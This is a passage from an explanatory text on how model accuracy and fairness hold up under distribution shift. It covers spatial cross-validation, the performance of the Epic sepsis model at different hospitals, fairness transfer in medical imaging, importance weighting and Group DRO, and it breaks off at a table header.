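In a buffered test, R² fell from 0.50 with no buffer to about 0.15 with a 50 km buffer and almost zero beyond 100 km. A second model given only latitude and longitude did about as well at every distance. Ploton and colleagues could also use a square's satellite and environmental data to predict its position to within about 25 km. The first model had apparently used those data mainly as a proxy for location.

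Unfamiliar conditions could also explain poor results far from the training data. To limit this effect, Ploton and colleagues left out test squares whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data, although unfamiliar combinations of familiar values could still occur. They also showed that checking the errors for a spatial pattern, as Ben-David did, would not have exposed the problem, because the model had fitted the pattern and the errors from random cross-validation no longer showed it.

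### Why spatial validation can be too pessimistic

A year later, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, objected that such tests do not measure map accuracy. They define map accuracy as an average over every cell, including cells next to training points, so a test that excludes these cells makes the map look less accurate than it is.

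Some researchers recommend probability sampling. This means choosing test locations by a random procedure that gives every map cell a known chance of selection, then measuring the true values there and averaging the model's errors. The estimate is unbiased however strongly neighbouring places resemble each other, because it relies on the random choice of locations rather than on assumptions about the landscape.

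To compare the methods, Wadoux and colleagues treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate each model's real error. They trained models on samples of 500 map cells that were evenly spread, randomly spread or clustered, and repeated this 500 times for each layout. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased for the even and random layouts but too optimistic for the clustered one. Both kinds of spatial cross-validation were too pessimistic for all three.

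Much of the buffered test's pessimism comes from the distance it put between test and training cells. It removed all training cells within 350 km of each test cell. The area measured 928 by 1,642 km, so with 500 randomly placed training cells, an average cell is only about 28 km from the nearest training cell.

However, the experiment does not show that the random score for central Africa is accurate. Field plots there formed dense clusters with large gaps between them, and Wadoux and colleagues also found random cross-validation too optimistic for this layout. The average accuracy of the whole map probably lies between the two scores, depending on how much of the map is close to a field plot.

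### One model, several correct scores

The two groups were estimating different quantities. Brenning and Suesse (2026) express this formally in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*. Any way of splitting the data creates a set of prediction tasks, each with its own features and distance to the nearest training point, and the score is the model's average loss over those tasks. The score is a good estimate of the average loss across a map only if the map requires a similar set of tasks.

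The earlier formula for a changed mix applies here, with distance bands as the groups. Suppose a model's average error is 10 within 20 km of a training point and 30 further away. A random split that tests only nearby points estimates the error as 10, and a spatial split that tests only distant ones estimates it as 30. On a map with 80% of its cells nearby, the average error is 14 (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30). In a distant country, it is 30 if conditions there are otherwise similar.

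Ben-David's census models show how the choice of split affects a comparison between models. One of them, a spatial model, also used the characteristics of neighbouring tracts and the pattern of errors around each tract. In a random split, the spatial model's typical error was 3.90 percentage points, against 4.96 for the plain linear model. When whole regions were held out, the errors were 5.09 and 5.16, so almost all of the advantage disappeared. The spatial model is clearly better for estimating a missing tract when its neighbours have labels, but hardly better for a region with no labels.

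A random split suits a model that will predict for places between well-spread training points. A model intended for a new state needs a test that holds out whole states. Even that test gives little evidence of how well the model will work in a new country, because the held-out states share national laws and institutions with the training states.

### Matching the test to the intended area

Many uses fall between these cases, with some predictions close to the training data and others far away. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) recommends folds that imitate the intended use. Its example, kNNDM, measures how far each place to be mapped is from its nearest training point, then chooses folds so that the test points have a similar range of distances to the remaining training points. The folds come out almost random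 when the training data are randomly spread, and resemble spatial blocks when the data are clustered.

Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with four layouts. The matched folds gave reliable estimates in three of them, including the clustered one. In the fourth, which required predicting a separate region, every kind of cross-validation underestimated the model's error.

Brenning and Suesse weight the test cases instead of adjusting the folds. They create test cases at many distances from the training data, then use raking to weight them so that their distances and features match those of the intended area. In their simulations, matching distance alone worked for clustered data but failed when the sample favoured one kind of environment and the outcome was harder to predict in some environments than in others.

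One study used weighted validation to estimate the error of a model of nitrogen dioxide pollution in Germany. Half of the 503 monitoring stations were in the most densely populated 2% of areas, where pollution is harder to predict, while most of the map was rural. The weighted error estimates were typically 15 to 35% lower than the unweighted ones, so ordinary validation had probably been too pessimistic here, even with random folds. But the weighted estimate relied heavily on a few rural stations and was only about as precise as one from 63 equally weighted stations.

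Neither method can test a model on tasks that the data do not contain. Meyer and Pebesma (2022) point out in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables* that if all the labelled cases come from one cluster, no split can show how the model performs 500 km away.

### The area of applicability

Another option is to mark the places where a validation score should not be trusted. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, call the remaining places the model's area of applicability. They find it in five steps:

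1. Put all features on a common scale and multiply each by its importance in the trained model.
2. For each new place, find the most similar training case and measure the distance between their features.
3. Divide this by the average distance between training cases. The result is the dissimilarity index, which is 0 for a place whose features exactly match a training case.
4. Calculate the same index for every training case, comparing it only with cases in other cross-validation folds.
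5. Take the 95th percentile of these values as a threshold, and exclude any new place above it.

The threshold has since changed, and *waywiser* (2023), a paper on software for assessing spatial models, gives it as the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. Another weakness is that a single unusual training case can bring a whole type of place into the area. The software described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore also counts the training cases within the threshold.

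Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on an artificial outcome between 0 and 1, which they calculated from the climate of each place in Europe. With 50 training points, the cross-validation error was 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it.

The area also depends on how the data are split for cross-validation. For a model with clustered training points, random and spatial cross-validation gave different areas, and each estimated the error in its own area fairly well. Random cross-validation estimated an error of 0.021 and gave a small area, where the true error was 0.024. Spatial cross-validation estimated an error of 0.039 and gave a larger area, where the true error was 0.043.

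These simulations had no Y|X-shift, because the outcome depended on climate in the same way everywhere. The method cannot detect such a shift in real data. In the earlier example of degree holders, a model's accuracy fell from 68% to 38% because fewer people in the target were fluent in the local language, which the data did not record. Every degree holder in the target still exactly matches someone in the training data, so they all have a dissimilarity index of 0 and lie inside the area of applicability. Any check that uses only features has this limitation, because it gives the same result for two targets with identical features but different outcomes.

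### Measuring geographic shift

Researchers have also tried to predict from the features alone how well a model will transfer. In *Quantifying geographic domain shift to decouple the geospatial transferability of human mobility*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict how many people commute between each pair of census tracts in a county. They trained each model on a single US state and tested it on counties in the other 47, a harder test than leaving out one state at a time. The best of four model types scored 0.60 on average, where 1 means the predicted and actual flows match completely.

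They compared these scores with two measures of shift. Mutual information shift is how much knowing a feature's value helps to tell whether a tract belongs to the source or the target, averaged over all features. Moran shift is Moran's I for the target's features minus Moran's I for the source's. For all four model types, transfer was worse when the mutual information shift was larger, and better when the target's features were more spatially clustered than the source's.

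Transfer scores also depended on direction, differing by up to 0.2 when the source and target states were swapped. Models trained in California, Florida or New Jersey generally did worse elsewhere than models from other states. Mutual information shift cannot explain this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions. Moran shift changes sign when the direction is reversed, so it could explain part of the asymmetry.

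Both measures are crude. Averaging over 133 features can hide a large change in the one that matters most, and examining features one at a time misses changes in how they combine. The evidence is correlational and comes from commuting in one country. The measures may help a developer choose which state to train on, but they use no outcomes from the target, so they cannot detect a Y|X-shift either.

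To measure a model's accuracy in the target population, the developer needs labels from that population, though sometimes only a few. With 100 randomly chosen degree holders, an accuracy of 38% has a standard error of about five points, so a developer who expected 68% would easily notice the fall. Detecting a fall of three points would take about 2,000 cases, which would reduce the standard error to about one point. The cases must also come from all over the target, because a sample of 100 people from one town would mostly reflect the model's accuracy in that town.

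## Does a medical model stay accurate and fair at a new hospital?

Hospitals eventually learn what happened to most of their patients, so they can test a model against those outcomes, which many other users of models can't do. The same model often scores very differently at different hospitals. A model can score lower without having got worse, because some hospitals' patients are harder to sort by risk.

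### Case mix, discrimination and calibration

A hospital's case mix, the blend of ages, illnesses and severity among its patients, affects a model's discrimination and calibration differently. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. Researchers usually measure it by the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual risks. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk will have the outcome.

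Suppose a model sorts patients into three levels of risk, and its predictions are exactly right at two hospitals with 1,000 patients each.

| Predicted and actual risk | General hospital | Referral hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 patients | 200 patients |
| 10% | 150 patients | 600 patients |
| 40% | 50 patients | 200 patients |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The AUROC is nine points lower at the referral hospital, although every predicted risk is still correct. It is higher at the general hospital because many patients there are at very low risk, and the model easily ranks them below the ill ones. Moving the model from the referral hospital to the general one would therefore raise the AUROC without making the predicted risks any more accurate. If every patient had a 10% risk, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an AUROC of 0.5.

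This example is an X-shift. A label shift has the opposite effect. Ill and healthy patients each keep the same distribution of scores, so the AUROC stays the same, but the predicted risks become wrong. A hospital therefore needs to check both the AUROC and the accuracy of the predicted risks.

### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

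Outside tests gave lower figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and 922,754 patients and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Site AUROCs ranged from 0.54, little better than guessing, to 0.72. By the review's estimate, 99.7% of this variation came from real differences between sites rather than chance. But with tens of thousands of patients per site, even modest differences produce a percentage close to 100, and the percentage doesn't show what caused them.

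In the same review, Epic's model for predicting whether a patient will deteriorate averaged 0.79, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own tests. Its model for predicting death within a year or less averaged 0.76, compared with 0.89.

Nine of the 11 sepsis sites were hospitals in a single network. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at those of these hospitals that had more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. Across the nine hospitals, the correlation between how common sepsis was and the AUROC is −0.80, but this depends heavily on two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis and the AUROC was about 0.55. Among the other seven, the correlation is only about −0.2.

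An early test of the Epic Sepsis Model, by the University of Michigan in 2021, found an AUROC of 0.63. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold for raising an alarm. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it wouldn't change the AUROC, which covers all thresholds.

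### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses an ensemble of decision trees, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, each of which had fine-tuned it. For each health system, they set the alarm threshold so that the model would flag 60% of septic patients before onset.

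| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 in all four systems, where version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Most of version 2's alarms were still false. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but four out of five patients flagged there did not develop sepsis, because the disease was so rare. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, with the same error rates, about half of MetroHealth's alarms would have been correct.

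The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so staff see many more alarms than you would expect from these figures. If we count each score separately, a hospital would have to check between 21 and 35 alarms to find one patient who will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

### Patients, workflow, definitions and timing

None of these studies measures how much of the variation between hospitals comes from patients, workflow, definitions or timing. Other tests of version 2 show how much each can matter. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran one locally trained model in nine hospitals of a Massachusetts system without showing staff its scores, then compared its results across 198,494 encounters. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas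 and colleagues (2026) ran Epic's standard model, without local tuning, in three hospitals of another system around Boston.

| What varied | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Health system | 0.82 to 0.92 | Wong and colleagues |
| Patients sent home from the emergency department, or admitted from it | 0.92 or 0.75 | Dutta and colleagues |
| Community or academic hospital | 0.90 or 0.88 | Dutta and colleagues |
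| Definition of sepsis | 0.85 to 0.94 | Dutta and colleagues |
| Highest score per patient, or every score | 0.86 or 0.62 | Tuttle and colleagues |

The model's performance differed by 17 points between patients who were sent home and those who were admitted, even with the same hospitals and definition of sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 0.3% of the patients sent home and 10% of those admitted. As in the referral hospital example, the admitted patients were more alike in risk, which probably explains much of the difference. The type of hospital mattered much less, with only two points between community and academic hospitals.

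The signs that indicate sepsis may also differ between patients. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) compared the departments of one hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the recorded variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Statistical significance depends partly on the number of patients, so these percentages may exaggerate the difference. They still suggest that moving a model between kinds of patients can involve a Y|X-shift as well as a change in case mix.

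The choice of sepsis definition made a difference of nine points, almost as much as the range across the four systems. All three definitions are in common use, one in research, one in hospital quality reports and one in public health surveillance. The result for "every score" is lower partly because it counts all the alarms a patient triggers and requires sepsis to follow within eight hours. When Tuttle and colleagues silenced further alarms for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, the AUROC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

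Workflow affects which patients a test of the model can include. Version 2 is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. This removed 9.8% of septic patients at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan, so the AUROC does not measure how well the model works for them.

A model can also look good by flagging patients whom doctors have already started to treat. Version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor. In one test that Dutta and colleagues cite, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers excluded scores from after treatment began. Version 2's performance depends less on these later scores. Wong and colleagues found that its AUROC was only one to three points lower when they excluded scores from after doctors ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

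Differences between published AUROCs are weak evidence that the patients differed unless the studies used the same definition of sepsis and counted scores in the same way. The four systems did both, so the likely causes of the ten-point range in their AUROCs are differences in patients, workflows and local versions of the model. The mix of patients is a plausible main cause, because the AUROC was higher where sepsis was rarer and more often began in the emergency department. But four systems are too few to rule out the other explanations.

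The mix of patients can also change within one hospital. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in sepsis alarms when the pandemic began, even though hospitals had fewer patients because of cancelled elective surgery.

### Models that were fair at only one site

A model can keep its overall accuracy at a new hospital and still become less fair. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise skin conditions in photographs from US patients. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points among other US patients and 12.86 points among patients in Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, had a different mix of conditions and, for at least one condition, sent more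 photographs per case, so several kinds of shift occurred at once.

The gap between patient groups can stay the same size even when the groups a model serves worse change. In the same study, a model trained in general intensive-care units had a gap of about seven points between age groups, both there and in the hospital's cardiac units. But patients aged 45 to 64 were among the worse-served groups in the general units and among the better-served groups in the cardiac units.

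Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether removing demographic shortcuts prevents such changes. Networks trained to detect disease in chest X-rays also learn to recognise a patient's age, sex and race, and may use them as clues to the diagnosis. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks and four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race), and compared ordinary training with five other methods. Some of these gave more weight to small or badly served groups. Others, called adversarial methods, penalised the model if a second network could identify the patient's group from the model's internal representation.

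The main measure of fairness was the gap between groups in missed diagnoses. Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 points between age groups. Models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of up to 0.82. Several of the other methods nearly closed the gap in Boston with little loss of AUROC. In recognising healthy X-rays, however, the fairer models had larger differences in calibration between groups.

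The researchers then tested the models on five other datasets, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness was much less consistent. In five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another three, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was positive but below 0.5. The correlation was −0.50 for pneumothorax by sex and race, and 0.98 for fluid around the lungs by age. Yang and colleagues also chose a new decision threshold for each dataset, which can change the fairness gap even if the scores remain equally good.

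A fairness gap changes when a shift affects one group more than another:

new gap = old gap + (change in error for group 1 − change in error for group 2).

One model trained in California wrongly called ill patients healthy at almost the same rate for women and men. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, opening a gap of about three points. Nothing in the Californian results had indicated that the move would affect women more.

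Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial training also did better than the other methods. The p-values reported for these comparisons, some as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, greatly overstate the certainty because they come from 1,000 resampled averages of only 42 test settings.

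Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) had more success in a narrower test. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, they added artificial X-rays to the training data from one collection. In a second collection, the gap in AUROC between the sexes shrank by 44.6%, and the average AUROC rose by 5.2%. The test used only one pair of collections, and the second had no records of race, so the test could not show whether racial fairness would also carry over.

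In a 2026 study, Wong and colleagues found that the sepsis model's performance in each group varied with how common sepsis was in that group, with no large additional differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity. But which group a model appears to serve worse can depend on the measure. In a Boston-area test by Tuttle and colleagues, also from 2026, the AUROC was 0.75 for patients over 69 and 0.87 for those under 34, which suggests the model serves older patients worse. Yet at the threshold Epic recommended for initial tests, the model caught 67% of septic patients in the older group and only 35% in the younger one. It also falsely flagged 32% of older patients without sepsis, compared with 1% of younger ones.

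### How far can a fairness gap grow?

If the shift is limited, it is sometimes possible to calculate a maximum for the new gap. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* does this for a fixed model. Under a label shift within each group, the gaps in missed diagnoses and false alarms stay the same, but the gap in the share of patients flagged can change. For two groups, it grows by at most the sum, over both groups, of

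change in disease frequency × |sensitivity − false-alarm rate|.

Suppose the model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in both groups. If the disease becomes ten percentage points more common in one group and five points less common in the other, the gap between the groups' flagging rates can grow by at most 0.7 × 10 + 0.7 × 5, or 10.5 points. If the disease becomes more common in both, the changes partly cancel.

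Under a covariate shift, the most that each group can add to the gap in flagging is

√[b × (1 − b) × V],

where b is the share of the group that the model flags at the old site. V measures how much the group's features have changed: it is the variance of the weights that would make the old patients resemble the new ones. With b = 0.2 and V = 0.25, one group could add 20 points. This limit is often too loose to be useful. In tests on income data from US states, it was informative only for some decision thresholds.

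Hospitals can estimate V without knowing any outcomes. But like other measures that use only features, V does not detect a Y|X-shift (a change in how outcomes depend on features), and such a shift can push the gap beyond the limit. The Colombian photographs also violated the label-shift assumption, because images of the same condition differed between datasets.

### When does enforcing equal performance help?

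During training, some developers require a model to perform equally well on every group. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) worked out when this requirement lowers the overall risk in a target population with a different mix of groups. Their analysis assumes a subpopulation shift, so a model's risk on each group stays the same.

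Suppose an ordinary model has a higher risk on the minority than on the majority. Let F be the risk of the best model that performs equally on both groups. The equal-risk model's overall risk is F in any mix, while the ordinary model's rises with the minority's share, so the two can change places, as in the earlier example of two models. Enforcing equality raises the overall risk when the majority's share of the target is above

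(minority risk − F) / (minority risk − majority risk).

For example, say the ordinary model is wrong on 5% of the majority and 25% of the minority, and the equal-risk model is wrong on 12% of both. The two models have the same overall error when the majority makes up (25 − 12)/(25 − 5), or 65%, of the target population. If the error rates can only be made equal by raising the majority's to 25%, requiring equality increases the overall error in any target population that includes the majority.

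If the best model for the target has equal risk in every group, training with the equal-risk requirement will find it, even when the training mix is badly skewed. Each equal-risk model has the same overall risk in every mix, so the skew doesn't change which of them looks best. A stricter requirement, equalised odds, makes error rates equal across groups among ill patients and also among healthy ones. The groups' shares among ill patients and among healthy patients can then change freely, as long as the disease is as common overall in the target as in training.

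Maity and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, the criminal-justice records mentioned earlier. On target data in which four groups defined by sex and race were the same size, a model required to meet equalised odds had an accuracy of 65.2%, compared with 63.4% without a strict requirement. On data with the original mix, accuracy was slightly lower with the requirement (66.0%) than without it (66.8%).

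Moving a model to a new hospital can break both main assumptions. The model's risk on each group may change, as it did in Colombia. The best model may also have unequal risks across groups, because some groups are harder to diagnose. If older patients have many conditions that resemble sepsis, making a model equally accurate for young and old could mean making it worse for the young.

### Local validation, recalibration and retraining

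Testing a model on a hospital's own patients shows whether it works there. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently before staff rely on it, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. The test should reflect how staff will use the model, including any muting of alarms. Testing predictions of rare outcomes requires a lot of data. If 3% of patients develop sepsis, 1,000 encounters include about 30 cases, and a sensitivity of 60% has a standard error of nine percentage points. With 10,000 encounters, the standard error falls to three points overall, but it is still nine for a group that makes up a tenth of the patients.

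Recalibration corrects the predicted risks without changing the rest of the model. Under a label shift, the hospital only needs to know how common the outcome is at each site. It converts each risk to odds (the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of no outcome) and multiplies by

(odds of the outcome at the new site) / (odds at the old site).

If sepsis falls from 5% to 2% of patients, a predicted risk of 20% becomes 8.8% after adjustment. When the model's errors don't fit this adjustment, the hospital can use local outcomes to estimate the actual risk at each score.

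Recalibration normally keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk, so it can't improve the AUROC and could not have fixed version 1 at the hospital where its AUROC was 0.54. For a system that only raises alarms, recalibration has the same effect as moving the alarm threshold. Hospitals need to set this threshold locally. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of septic patients required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. A single recalibration for all patients can leave opposite errors in two groups, such as risks that are too high for women and too low for men. Recalibrating each group separately fixes this if each has enough data, but it doesn't guarantee equal rates of missed diagnoses.

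Only retraining can adapt the model when different signs matter at the new hospital. It is hard to tell how much retraining has improved sepsis prediction, because version 2 introduced local tuning and a new type of model at the same time. The untuned version had an AUROC of 0.86 in one Boston-area system, and a locally trained one had 0.89 in another, but different patients and methods could explain the 0.03 gap. Even with local tuning, AUROC varied by 0.10 across the four systems, as one would expect if some hospitals' patients are harder to rank.

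Retraining needs far more data than the other remedies. Patel and colleagues note that Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for tuning version 2. The two smallest hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues had 11,215 encounters between them in five and a half months, with 102 cases of sepsis. Even if they pooled their records, they would need about 17 months to reach 35,000. Until then, a small hospital can still test the model silently and choose its own threshold.

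## How can a model be trained when the future mix of known groups is uncertain?

A developer may have to train one model for many populations, such as a sepsis model used in hospitals with different patients. If the groups are known and only their shares can change, the training method can account for those changes. This is easiest when the developer already knows the target population's mix.

### When the target mix is known

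The weights that correct a test score for a new mix can also be used in training. Each example's loss is multiplied by its group's target share divided by its source share, and training minimises the average weighted loss. Statisticians call this importance weighting. With unlimited data, it finds the best model for the target mix.

With limited data, weighting makes the model less stable. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of 1,000 training cases and 50% of the target. Each minority case gets a weight of 5 and each majority case a weight of 0.56, so the model depends heavily on which 100 minority cases were sampled. The unequal-weighting effect, introduced earlier for re-weighted test scores, is 2.8 here, so the weighted data are about as informative as 360 equally weighted cases. *FOSSIL* (2025) calls this number the effective sample size.

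Full weighting can therefore be the wrong choice even when the developer knows the target mix exactly. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, worked this out for a linear model in which two groups share slopes but have different intercepts. Let α and β be the minority's shares of the source and target, and p the minority share that the weights imitate. Apart from unavoidable noise, the squared error on the target has two parts:

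error from a single intercept = [β(1 − p)² + (1 − β)p²] × D²

error from limited data = σ² × [p²/α + (1 − p)²/(1 − α)] × (d + 1)/n

where D is the difference between the intercepts, σ² the variance of the noise, d the number of features and n the number of training cases. The first part is smallest at p = β, which is full weighting, and the second at p = α, which is no weighting. The table continues the example with D = 1, σ² = 1 and 99 features.

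| Minority share that the weights imitate | Error from a single intercept | Error from limited data | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no weighting) | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 29% (best) | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 50% (full weighting) | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

Full weighting does slightly worse than no weighting. With 10,000 cases, the best share rises to 46%. For other models, Holstege and colleagues weight held-out data to match the target, then search for the training weights that give the lowest error on those data. This generally improved existing methods, especially when the training set or the minority group was small.

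### Guarding against every mix

Without a known target mix, there are no shares from which to calculate weights. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead starts from a set of possible targets, called the ambiguity set, and looks for the model whose highest risk over that set is as low as possible. In Group DRO, the set contains every mix of the known groups. The method minimises

the maximum, over all mixes q, of Σ q(g) × R(g)

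where the shares q(g) add up to one. If M is the highest group risk, then for any mix

Σ q(g) × R(g) ≤ Σ q(g) × M = M,

and a population made up entirely of the worst-served group has a risk of exactly M. The worst mix therefore puts all its weight on one group, and Group DRO minimises the highest group risk.

Many of these mixes are implausible. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out that a developer with better information can limit how far the shares may move. For example, if the minority's share will be between 10% and 40% and its risk is higher than the majority's, the worst permitted mix has a 40% minority share. As long as the minority's risk stays higher, the problem is the same as importance weighting for that mix.

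### The algorithm, step by step

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a version of Group DRO for large networks. It adjusts the group weights and the model in turn:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
3. Compute the model's loss on the example, and multiply the group's weight by e^(step size × loss).
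4. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to one again.
5. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight. Then return to step 2.

In practice each round uses a batch of examples, which can come from several groups. Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 0.8, and the step size is 1. Multiplying gives 0.5 × e^0.2 = 0.61 and 0.5 × e^0.8 = 1.11. After division by their total, the weights are 0.35 and 0.65. (If the round had sampled only the second group, its weight would have risen to 0.69.)

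If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the second group would have more than 99% of the weight. But the extra weight makes the model better on that group and often worse on the first, and the weights settle once the two losses are equal. If the first group's loss stays lower however the groups are weighted, its weight shrinks to almost nothing.

For convex losses, such as that of logistic regression, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the worst-group loss of the model averaged over T rounds approaches the best possible value at a rate of 1/√T. Some fixed set of weights would give the same model, but finding those weights requires solving the Group DRO problem first. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and there may be no fixed weights that match Group DRO's solution. In a small example that Sagawa and colleagues constructed, Group DRO's solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while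 any fixed weights give 1.0.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with a spurious correlation between an attribute and the label. They made Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide how the second relates to the first.

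| Dataset | Label | Misleading attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background of land or water | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Sex | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither | Negation in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 pairs with negation where the second follows |

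According to counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), 24% of the women in CelebA are blond but only 2% of the men are. In MultiNLI, 76% of the sentence pairs with a word such as "never" in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with 30% of the other pairs.

### When a network fits every training example

Large networks can fit all their training examples. When the loss is close to zero in every group, Group DRO has little effect, because it works by giving more weight to groups with higher loss.

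Importance weighting can lose its effect as a deep network trains. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 1:256 to 256:1. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weightings gave results indistinguishable from unweighted training. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that the effect faded in a similar way.

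Linear classifiers suggest a reason. If a straight line can separate two classes perfectly, long training moves the line towards the position with the widest margin between them. That position depends on where the examples nearest the line lie, so weighting some examples more heavily does not change it.

In the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, networks trained in the ordinary way correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group of all three datasets. On new examples, their worst-group accuracy was only 60.0% on Waterbirds, 41.1% on CelebA and 65.7% on MultiNLI. Group DRO with the usual settings raised the Waterbirds figure to 76.9% but barely changed the other two. The networks fitted the training examples from rare groups but did not generalise well to new examples from those groups.

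### Strong regularisation and early stopping

Sagawa and colleagues fixed this by keeping the networks from fitting every training example. One method was a much stronger ℓ2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. They raised the multiple from the usual 0.0001 to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds. The other method was early stopping, or ending training after a few passes through the data.

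When a network has to make some training errors, the training method affects which groups they occur in. With ordinary training, they occurred in the rare groups. Under the strong penalty, ordinary training's worst-group accuracy on new images dropped to 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA. Group DRO with the same penalty reached 84.6% and 86.7%. The penalty did not help on MultiNLI, but early stopping raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy there to 77.7%.

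Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy. On Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points in the smallest group (waterbirds on land) and 1.0 in the largest (landbirds on land). Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group and 0.03 for the largest, so the smallest group keeps a high weight even after its training loss has fallen. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

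The next table gives their results after tuning each method. "Equal weighting" means drawing training examples from every group equally often. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Dataset | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Equal weighting, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
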